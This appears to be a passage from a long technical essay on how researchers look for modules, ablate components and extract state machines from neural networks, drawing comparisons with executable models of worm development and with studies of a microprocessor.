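The team therefore proposed drawing goals at random from a large set of goals that share the same sub-problems, so that no network gets the same goal twice. They had not tested their explanation when they published it, and they acknowledged that their program might simply be unable to find modular solutions.

They also found that the earlier papers had not defined a modular change of goal, so they tried to define it themselves. Under their definition, a change is modular if there are two networks, one good at each goal, that differ only inside a single module. A reader pointed out that a large network can often do its task with about a tenth of its parameters. A change between almost any two goals would then count as modular, because one could call that tenth the module and change nothing else. The team accepted the objection.

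Another reader tried a version of the random-goals experiment with gradient descent. The network was given two handwritten digits side by side. In the ordinary version, it had to output their sum, *x* + *y*. In the other, it had to output *ax* + *by*, where *a* and *b* were whole numbers that changed every ten passes through the data, except that the last ten passes used the plain sum. The reader then replaced one digit but not the other and measured how much the network's activations changed relative to their size. In a network with a separate part for each digit, many activations should stay the same.

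The average change was 0.68 in the ordinary networks and 0.55 in those with varying goals, about a fifth lower. This hints that varying goals have an effect under gradient descent too, but there were only about four runs of each kind, and one or two others failed to learn at all. The reader was also unhappy with the measure because it would fall, for instance, if the activations gained a large constant component, which has nothing to do with modules.

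### How much depends on the search

Other groups' results with related models suggest that the details the team considered unimportant can matter a great deal. Qin and colleagues studied simulated networks of ten genes. For the first 500 generations, their program rewarded networks that could restore one pattern of gene activity after random disturbances. After that, the networks also had to restore a second pattern, with five genes the same and five reversed. Following this change, modularity fell when the best ten networks always survived and the program chose parents through small contests. It rose when no network had guaranteed survival and the chance of reproducing was proportional to a network's score.

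Qin and colleagues could often improve a tangled network by manually deleting every connection between its two halves. So better modular solutions existed, but the program had not found them, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

Tosh, in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (2016), also found that a search can miss better networks that exist. Large networks with a fixed modular layout performed better on the task than non-modular ones, but when the connections could evolve gradually, the networks always got stuck in non-modular solutions. Copying an existing module whole, as sometimes happens with genes in evolution, seemed a more promising way to evolve modular networks.

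Whether modules evolve also depends on the kind of mutation. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) report that simulations which mutate a connection by adding a random number do not produce modules, except in special situations. Multiplying by a random number does produce them when the goals are modular, and they consider this more biologically realistic. Multiplication lets weak connections stay weak. For example, multiplying a connection of strength 0.01 by 1.5 gives 0.015, while adding 0.5 gives 0.51. Gradient descent adds to weights or subtracts from them, so it may not have this advantage.

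In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, modularity did not evolve in a model of hosts and parasites with alternating targets, under any combination of settings. Clune and colleagues, however, did get modular networks by varying the goals on the retina task. They used essentially the same mutation rules as Kashtan and Alon, and the effect was strong only when the goals changed quickly enough. Kashtan and Alon's 2005 finding is therefore probably real, but it seems to hold only for some search procedures, so it is a poor basis for predicting what gradient descent will do.

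### Making connections expensive

The experiments by Clune and colleagues mainly tested a different explanation, that modules evolve because connections use resources and time. An animal has to build its nerve fibres, supply them with energy and wait for signals to travel along them. Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed at "left and right" and evolved one set of networks for performance alone. In a second set, they also favoured networks with few, short connections, but only in a quarter of the selection decisions. Each set consisted of 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

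| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | never | 56% of runs |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, the researchers changed the goal once for networks that already performed perfectly. The modular networks adapted much faster, as Kashtan and Alon's theory would predict, although they had not been selected for adaptability.

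Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at almost every combination, including many non-modular ones with high connection costs, so selection for performance alone does not favor modularity. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. Making mutations delete connections ten times as often as they added them did not have the same effect as selecting for low connection cost.

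A connection cost raised *Q* even on a task that needs information from the whole retina at once, although by less than on the modular task. A high *Q* therefore does not guarantee that the modules match sub-problems a person would recognise. In biology, the theory is most convincing for brains and blood vessels. Clune and colleagues admit that the costs of connections between genes or proteins need more research.

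Ordinary training does not penalize a network's connections, but developers can add a penalty. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes networks that learned to navigate simple environments through reinforcement learning, which is training with rewards. As the penalty on connections increased, the networks split into separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement, but performance collapsed when the penalty became much larger. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that modern training methods tend not to produce modular solutions, even for clearly modular tasks. Adding a penalty inspired by the noise in biological neurons did produce modular solutions, and networks that started out modular also learned new combinations of familiar elements more easily.

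### Clusters in networks trained the ordinary way

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for modules in networks that nobody had designed to have any. They used the normalised cut instead of *Q*. They divided the total strength of the connections leaving each cluster of neurons by the total strength of all its neurons' connections, counting those inside the cluster twice, and then added up the results. A low score means well-separated clusters. The two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29, and the two halves of the fully connected network score 9/15 + 9/15, or 1.2.

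Many of their networks had been pruned by setting the weakest 90% of weights to zero. Pruning alone can create clusters by accident. To check for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, typically 50 times, and tested whether the real network was more clustered than the shuffled versions.

Clustering depended on the type of network. Simple networks that classified small images were often more clustered than their shuffled versions, especially if they had been trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. Small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, gave mixed results, and pruning did not make them more clustered than their shuffled versions. Larger networks, which other researchers had trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, were more clustered than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled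 versions.

Filan and colleagues also used a task similar to the retina task. The network received two digits side by side and had to output the last digit of their sum, so it could process each half separately before combining the results. Relative to shuffled versions of themselves, these networks were more clustered than networks given the same digit twice, but their raw clustering scores were no better.

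The differences were often small. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), divided networks into four clusters. Pruned networks trained on handwritten digits without dropout scored 2.00 on average, compared with 2.04 for their shuffled versions. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing were more clustered than every one of their 320 shuffled versions. Of the ten trained on small photographs, only one was more clustered than all of its shuffled versions, and five were less clustered than all of theirs. The researchers described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

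They did find that clustering came from learning. Networks that memorised the labels of random images were more clustered than their shuffled versions, while networks that trained on such images without learning the labels generally were not. But this result may depend on how modularity is measured. The AI Safety Camp team reported Filan as saying that the group later repeated its experiments with a different measure and found no more modularity than chance would produce.

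Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped neurons by function rather than wiring, using *Q* to find the best groups. They compared two reasonable families of similarity measures, one based on how neurons respond to inputs and the other on how changing them affects the network's output. Dropout greatly increased modularity, but the two families produced quite different groups, even within the same network.

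This complicates drawing a statechart of a network. Each object in a statechart needs a rule for which inputs change its state and a rule for what it sends to other objects. A cell has both inside one membrane. If a network's neurons fall into different groups when sorted by their inputs than when sorted by their effects, a modeller has no obvious place to draw the boundaries between objects.

### Networks trained to be sparse

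Since then, some researchers have stopped looking for parts in ordinary networks and begun training networks that should be easier to take apart. In the main example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. This resembles a connection cost, but it sets a fixed limit on the number of connections instead of penalizing each one.

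The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One was to decide whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. They compared sparse models with dense models, the ordinary kind with few zero weights, that predicted code equally well. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task fell sharply.

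The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes one value for whether there is an opening quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head tests whether the average is above a threshold. The average falls as a list gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Like the best predictions from the models of the worm's gonad, this one came from a proposed mechanism and concerned behaviour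 that the researchers had not used to find that mechanism.

Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand. They chose these because they looked simple, and each took about a day. A small circuit is also not the same as a module. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The six main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. Each circuit is a short path through a network that is still quite tangled, and some of the circuit's nodes have other functions on other text.

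Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the model's size improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and hope instead for a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

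A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models one at a time, including weights in OpenAI's coding model. They could not do this for Pythia-70m, a small dense model. However, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each, so a weight that can be explained is not necessarily isolated.

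To learn about dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They gave the dense model code containing a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's value for the type of mark to "single", and used a bridge to translate that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to answer with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models and hand-picked values, so they show that a dense model can contain something that corresponds to a part of a sparse one, but not how often this happens. Bridging a whole frontier model would take far too much computation, so Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart for one important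 kind of behaviour at a time, such as deception or refusing requests.

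## Can removing parts reveal how a system works?

Biologists learned much of what they know about the worm's vulva by destroying cells and disabling genes, and interpretability researchers work in a similar way when they ablate parts of a network. The results can be misleading, because removing a part can stop a behaviour that the part does not produce, or change nothing even though the part has a function. The clearest examples come from machines that people designed, because engineers already know how those work.

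### Taking a radio apart

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined how biologists would study a broken transistor radio. He studied how cells kill themselves. Scientists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on this, and he felt that the more facts they gathered, the less they understood. A radio has only about a hundred components, so he reasoned that a method that fails on a radio is unlikely to succeed on a cell.

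His imaginary biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone finds that removing one wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which they name the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that the radio needs, shows that the radio can play without the rod, and names the object the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which part the radio needs.

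In the worm's vulva, *lin-15* is something like this switch. Precursor cells normally need the anchor cell to take vulval fates, but in a *lin-15* mutant they can take those fates without it.

Eventually the biologists have a complete catalogue of the radio's parts and connections, and of what happens when each part is missing. Lazebnik asks whether they could now repair it. They could if one part had visibly burned out. But the radio, like all living cells, has adjustable parts, and if several of these were out of tune, the biologists probably couldn't repair it, because those parts would look normal and have the right connections.

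An engineer could repair the radio, and Lazebnik thinks this is because engineers have a formal language for describing systems. Their diagrams follow fixed rules and give the value of each component, so any engineer can read them and calculate from them. Biologists tend to draw a favourite protein in the middle of a web of arrows. Lazebnik concluded that biology needs a formal language too. Executable modelling partly meets that need, since a statechart has fixed rules and a computer can run it. But Lazebnik also wanted the language to be quantitative, and most executable models leave the quantities out.

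### Three games on a chip

Fifteen years later, the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording actually ran a similar test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64 home computers. Other researchers had photographed it under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulator that computes the state of every transistor.

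Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator started each game and ran it for ten seconds with nobody playing. They then damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
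| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor on the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, though someone who got such results from a brain might claim to have found a part that was. Each transistor belongs to some simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and a game presumably fails if its program needs that circuit before the first frame. The finding is unlikely to hold for a fourth game. Forcing a transistor on is also not quite the same as removing it, because a transistor that is stuck on can disrupt circuits that would have worked without it.

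Jonas and Kording tried other standard tools of neuroscience. They sorted the transistors into several types by their wiring, although the chip has only one physical type. Some transistors switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting it. As in brains, activity was only weakly correlated between most pairs of transistors but strongly coordinated across larger groups. Average activity in different regions had rhythms that resembled brain waves and were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, where the chip stores numbers, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. When the chip ran Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. They also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns,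 some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory.

Many of these findings were true, but none of them explained how the chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, stores the result and fetches the next one. Jonas and Kording describe this as a finite state machine, so the explanation they hoped for was much like an executable model. Lack of data can't have been the problem, since they could observe and alter everything.

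They blame the choice of behaviour for much of the failure. Starting a game involves many kinds of operation at once, so a failed start reveals little about which one broke. They think they would have learned more from the damage if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, or if they had controlled which instruction it was executing at that moment. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could have searched for one. Removing larger pieces, such as the separate graphics chip, might show roughly where a function is located, but they don't count that as understanding.

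### Designed, evolved and trained

Jonas and Kording concede that a small team designed the chip, whereas brains evolved, and that one should be cautious about generalising from one to the other. A neuroscientist gives this difference much more weight in the essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate. A game's programmer doesn't have to think about transistors, and the same program can run on different hardware, so it's no surprise that the activity of one transistor has little to do with the game. Learning in a brain or a neural network doesn't keep levels separate in this way. It gradually adjusts the connections according to how well the whole system performs, which may tie the internal parts more closely to the outside world.

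The essayist points out that the methods that failed on the chip have had some success on brains and neural networks. Neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to one particular celebrity and have erased specific memories in animals, and interpretability researchers can change a model's behaviour by turning up chosen features. The essayist offers only a guess at why the methods have worked better there, and doesn't think these successes thoroughly explain either system.

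This is a good reason not to generalise from the chip study to all uses of ablation. But it is a stronger argument for recording what parts respond to than for removing them. A part can be closely related to something in the world and still not be needed, like the cat neurons that Naomi Saphra described.

### When either of two parts is enough

Some language models have components that take over when others are disabled. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads across 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The next word should be "Mary", and a few "name mover" heads copy that name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads that normally do little of this work began to do it.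 The researchers called these other heads "backup name movers".

Something similar happened with the model's multi-layer perceptrons. Removing any one of them, except the first, left the model able to do the task, but removing all of them after the first did not. An experimenter who had tried only single removals might have concluded that these layers don't matter.

The simplest case has two parts, and whether the behaviour needs one or both of them determines what each experiment will show.

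| | Remove one part | Remove both | Remove both, then restore one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | no change | behaviour lost | behaviour returns |
| Both parts are needed | behaviour lost | behaviour lost | still lost |
| Neither part matters | no change | no change | no change |

Single removals give the same result in the top and bottom rows, so telling them apart requires removing both parts. For GPT-2 small, that means testing (144 × 143)/2 = 10,296 pairs of heads. This is feasible, but a behaviour may have two backups, and finding them would mean testing groups of three heads, of which there are 487,344. Researchers who want more detail study the connections between components. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of these (Khadka, 2026, *MechRL*), which make about 512 million pairs. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, cites a proof that, in the worst case, the number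 of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

The worst case need not be typical, and a researcher who already knows part of a circuit can save work by starting with that part. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) first removed GPT-2 small's three main name mover heads. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 0.28, from 2.57. When they also removed the eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head individually.

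To find backups, the researchers ablated each of the other 141 heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name movers removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This took 284 runs on a set of prompts, including two reference runs. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a ranking based on single removals and 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When the researchers instead began by removing other groups of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method doesn't simply pick out heads that matter in any damaged model.

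Gong and colleagues also prove that the problem is one of identifiability. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, the same influence on the output and the same effect when removed alone, so measuring these more accurately can't distinguish them. However, the shortcut depends on knowing what to remove first. Without that knowledge, trying each head in turn as the starting point means testing every pair.

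Parts that each contribute a little can look like backups for one another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that answer questions about pictures that conflict with general knowledge. In one model, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers. For 85.5% of those answers, removing any one head alone would not have been enough to cause the change, though each head contributed a little. In another model the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

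### Self-repair in language models

When part of a network is removed, later parts sometimes compensate, which researchers call "self-repair". In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual statements. When they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often increased its support for the model's preferred answer. Late perceptron layers, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that training with dropout produces such backups, but this model was trained without it.

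Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. Changes in later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score rose when they removed a helpful head. They doubted that self-repair has a single clear explanation.

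Some self-repair happens because a language model rescales its running list of numbers before it produces an answer. Removing one contribution often makes the numbers smaller overall, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this effect, which does not involve backup parts.

Another part of the apparent repair may come from a later component that stops counteracting the removed one. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting. The score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though nothing has taken over the early component's work.

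This kind of opposition appears to be common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The models learn to do this during training, and a layer reverses more when the previous layer has written more strongly.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair as a whole comes from opposition that was there before the ablation. They gave four models statements to judge true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of only deleting this signal, the researchers changed it by degrees. If a neuron has the value *t* on a true statement and *f* on the matching false one, and *m* is halfway between them,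 then setting it to *v* on the true statement gives a "dose" of

*λ* = 2(*v* − *m*)/(*t* − *f*)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 replaces it with the signal for "false". If *t* is 3 and *f* is 1, then *m* is 2, and setting the neuron to zero, a common form of ablation, gives a dose of −2. This removes the signal for "true" but also adds a signal for "false" twice as strong as a false statement would produce. Replacing the value with its average over many inputs is safer, but the dose still varies between statements.

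Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other components contributed to the right answer at each dose. Most contributions followed a straight line, *E* = *c* + *γλ*, between doses of 1 and −1. If a backup switched on when the signal disappeared, its contribution should have stayed flat and then jumped. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope *γ* reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those, so they supported the answer more as the signal weakened. One neuron in Google's Gemma model worked against the right answer in the intact model but supported it once the researchers pushed the signal far enough towards the wrong answer.

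The straight lines are good evidence against a switch in these models, but they come mainly from one task with a one-word answer. The researchers also tested the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule and three did not. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the reversals between neighbouring layers in that model, so the reversals cannot explain its backup heads. Some backups may therefore really be dormant, while others only stop opposing a signal that has gone.

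How much a model recovers also depends on what researchers remove. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models do not repair the loss of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. But *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads reduced this ability by at most 63.7% in the models tested, and by only 3.6% in GPT-2 large. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that one model for making predictions from tables of data typically did not recover from damage to its early layers.

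### What ablation can establish

If removing a part reliably stops a behaviour, the part is causally relevant under the conditions of the experiment. This holds for worms and for networks, provided that researchers also remove other parts to rule out general damage. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports such a comparison in a network trained on the gene activity of single cells. Some of the network's attention heads seemed to have learned which genes regulate which, but removing them did not affect its predictions about what happens when a gene is disturbed. Removing 20 random heads made those predictions slightly worse. The predictions therefore depended more on other heads than on the ones that looked most meaningful.

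Ablation can also find parts that other methods miss. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of why models flatter their users, reports that removing one attention head affected this behaviour, although six measures of how heads distribute their attention had not identified that head.

A removal that changes nothing is much weaker evidence. The CCR9 knockout, for example, had a clear effect only when the cells had to compete with normal ones. In a neural network, researchers can take a similar precaution by testing a part again after removing others or, more drastically, after removing every other part of the same kind. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small network in which removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only 1%, yet the network still reached 98% accuracy when that was the only induction head left. Biologists did much the same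 when they isolated a vulval precursor cell and found that it takes fate 1 on its own.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds that methods that only remove parts can't fully recover a pair of parts when either one is enough on its own. The circuits were more complete when researchers also ran the reverse test, restoring parts in a run with a corrupted input.

None of these experiments is enough to establish what a part does. The size of the drop is a poor guide because it combines the loss of the part with every change that follows. Researchers can separate the two by varying a signal gradually and recording how later parts respond. They can also swap in values from another input, which keeps the signal within its normal range. Biologists can similarly watch a process unfold. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene activity in single cells, compares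 that field's position to the one Jonas and Kording described, and recommends combining many interventions with recordings over time. Researchers needed such recordings to test the prediction about timing in the worm's vulva, because the final pattern of cell fates doesn't show which signal came first.

An executable model makes it easier to use these results together, because one set of rules has to reproduce them all. Fisher and colleagues' 2007 model of the vulva had passed its tests on the single mutants, and only a worm with two mutations showed that a link was missing.

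## Can a trained network be rewritten as a readable program?

The hand-built curve detector showed that people can rewrite a small piece of a network. A real counterpart to an executable cell model would reproduce a whole network, or at least one whole behaviour, in rules that people can read and run. Researchers have tried several ways to produce such surrogate programs, and their success depends heavily on the type of network and the task it was trained on.

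### Statecharts around a network, not inside it

Nobody seems to have published a statechart or a set of live sequence charts of what happens inside a trained network. The nearest work, *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020), models what happens around a network. It uses a method closely related to live sequence charts, in which each scenario describes one behaviour and can request, wait for or block events.

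One of Katz's examples is DeepRM, which uses a network to assign computing resources to waiting jobs. The network sometimes picks a job that doesn't exist, so DeepRM's programmers added a rule that overrides it. Katz would write such rules as scenarios. Another scenario, representing the network, waits for an input and then requests every output the network could give. The other scenarios may block some of these outputs. When the model runs, the software runs the real network and uses the highest-scoring output that no scenario has blocked.

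This makes the override rules easier to read and check, but the network remains a black box. *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations* (2025) similarly lets a state machine call a network as a single operation from one of its states. Researchers trying to describe the inside of a network have used simpler languages than statecharts.

### Extracting a state machine from a recurrent network

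Before transformers became standard, most networks that processed text were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each one. It is therefore a state machine, though one with far too many possible states to list. The question is whether a machine with a few states would behave the same way.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, studied networks that accept or reject strings of symbols. Their method builds two state machines and uses each to find mistakes in the other:

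1. A learning algorithm asks the network to classify various short strings, and proposes the smallest state machine that fits the answers.
2. A second program divides the network's possible state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state. At first there is only one region.
3. The program explores both machines together until it finds a string on which they disagree.
4. The real network classifies that string. If the proposed machine was wrong, the learning algorithm uses the string to add states. If the machine made of regions was wrong, the program splits a region in two.
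5. The process repeats until the two machines agree or time runs out.

Agreement doesn't prove that either machine matches the network, since both could be wrong about the same string. But the method adds a state to the proposed machine only when an actual string requires it. An older method, which divided the range of each number in the state vector into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

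The new method recovered the correct machine in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, whose machines have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and in 36 cases the extracted machine matched the language exactly.

The algorithm worked less well on strings with balanced brackets. No finite machine can handle unlimited nesting, so each machine it proposed was correct only up to a certain depth, and each counterexample added one more level. It reached a depth of eight before the time limit. It also found an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training examples correctly.

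The method failed on a network that had been trained to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples correctly. The extraction soon showed that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes the algorithm proposed a machine with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance, and then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small machine to represent.

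Even so, the attempt was useful because it revealed a specific disagreement that ordinary testing had missed, as the model checker did when it found a link missing from the model of the worm's vulva. This time the error was in the network, which had failed to learn the intended rule, rather than in the model.

A small state machine can also be hard to interpret. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* examines state machines extracted from recurrent networks that choose actions. Researchers had reduced these machines to the fewest possible states, which sometimes merges states that mean different things. A biologist would have a similar problem with a model that merged two cell types because they happened to respond alike in every experiment so far.

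### Shortcuts

A transformer processes all the symbols in a text in parallel, rather than reading them one at a time and updating a single state. It has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of symbols. How, then, can it do a task that seems to need one step per symbol?

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, answered this for finite state machines. A simple case is parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A state machine for parity has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even" and switches whenever it reads a 1. On the string 1011 it works like this:

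| Symbol read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | odd | odd | even | odd |
| Number of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The machine computes the fourth state from the third. But the counts in the bottom row give the fourth state directly, because 3 is odd whatever the previous state was. A transformer can do this in one layer. Its attention counts the 1s for every position at once, and its perceptron then determines whether each count is odd.

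Counting works for parity, but Liu and colleagues proved that every finite state machine has some shortcut. The general method combines the effects of symbols instead of following the state. In parity, a 1 means "switch" and a 0 means "stay". The first two symbols of 1011 together mean "switch", and the last two together mean "stay", because two switches cancel out. Combined, they mean "switch", so the machine ends in "odd". Each round of combining doubles the length covered, so 1,024 symbols need ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. For many machines, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with the length of the input. The main exceptions are machines like the one that tracks the order of five objects as they swap places, where a fixed number of layers is almost certainly not enough.

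Liu and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on a wide variety of state machines and found that the transformers learned shortcuts with ordinary training. These shortcuts were brittle and often failed on strings longer than those in training.

This is a serious problem for drawing a transformer as a statechart. The parity machine would give the right answer for every string, and researchers might find "odd" or "even" in the network's activations at each position, but the arrows between the states would be wrong. Changing the third state from "even" to "odd" in the machine would also change the fourth. In the one-layer transformer, changing the result at the third position would have no effect on the fourth, because the transformer computes the fourth directly from the symbols. The intermediate results of the general method aren't even states, since "stay" describes what two symbols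 do, not whether the count is odd or even at that point.

In the development of the worm's vulva, by contrast, the order of events is part of the explanation, so a model that predicted the right cell fates but not the order of events would leave out what modellers wanted to know.

### When a state machine does fit

Some networks appear to carry a state from step to step. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) describes networks that had to track the order of five items as lines of Python code rearranged them. A transformer lost track when the code rarely printed the current order. A linear recurrent network, which updates a state after each symbol, could learn the task. One of its heads seems to hold the state, because it was the only head that made the answers worse when rescaled.

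A transformer can also work step by step if it writes down its intermediate results. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that a result computed in a late layer can't return to an earlier layer within the same pass, but if the model writes the result out as text, the text becomes part of the next input. Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained to write out their steps learned the step-by-step solution. A state model may therefore suit a transformer's sequence of written steps better than the calculation behind a single word.

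In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) directly tested when a transformer's activations support a state machine. Small transformers learned to predict symbols from a process with four hidden states and known probabilities of moving between them. X then sorted the activations into four clusters, treated each cluster as a state, and measured how far the probabilities of moving between clusters were from the true ones. A zero in the table would mean a perfect match.

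| How clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Trained network, states shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the first row, the untrained network gives nearly the same state machine as the trained one, so most of that structure comes from the symbols, not from anything the network learned. Training clearly helped only in the middle row. In the bottom row, no state machine could be recovered, although the network predicted the symbols almost as well as is theoretically possible. So a network can do a task very well without its activations falling into recognisable states.

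Interventions gave slightly more favourable results. When the symbols revealed the state clearly, X replaced the activations at one position with the average for a chosen state. This moved the network's predictions much closer to the correct ones for that state, while using the average for a wrong state moved them further away. The clusters therefore affected the output, even if training hadn't created them.

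### Decompiling a transformer

If state machines are often the wrong language for transformers, a language based on what transformers do might work better. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Researchers have mainly used it to turn programs into weights, rather than weights into programs. As Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, this gives them networks whose correct circuits are known, unlike those of ordinary trained transformers.

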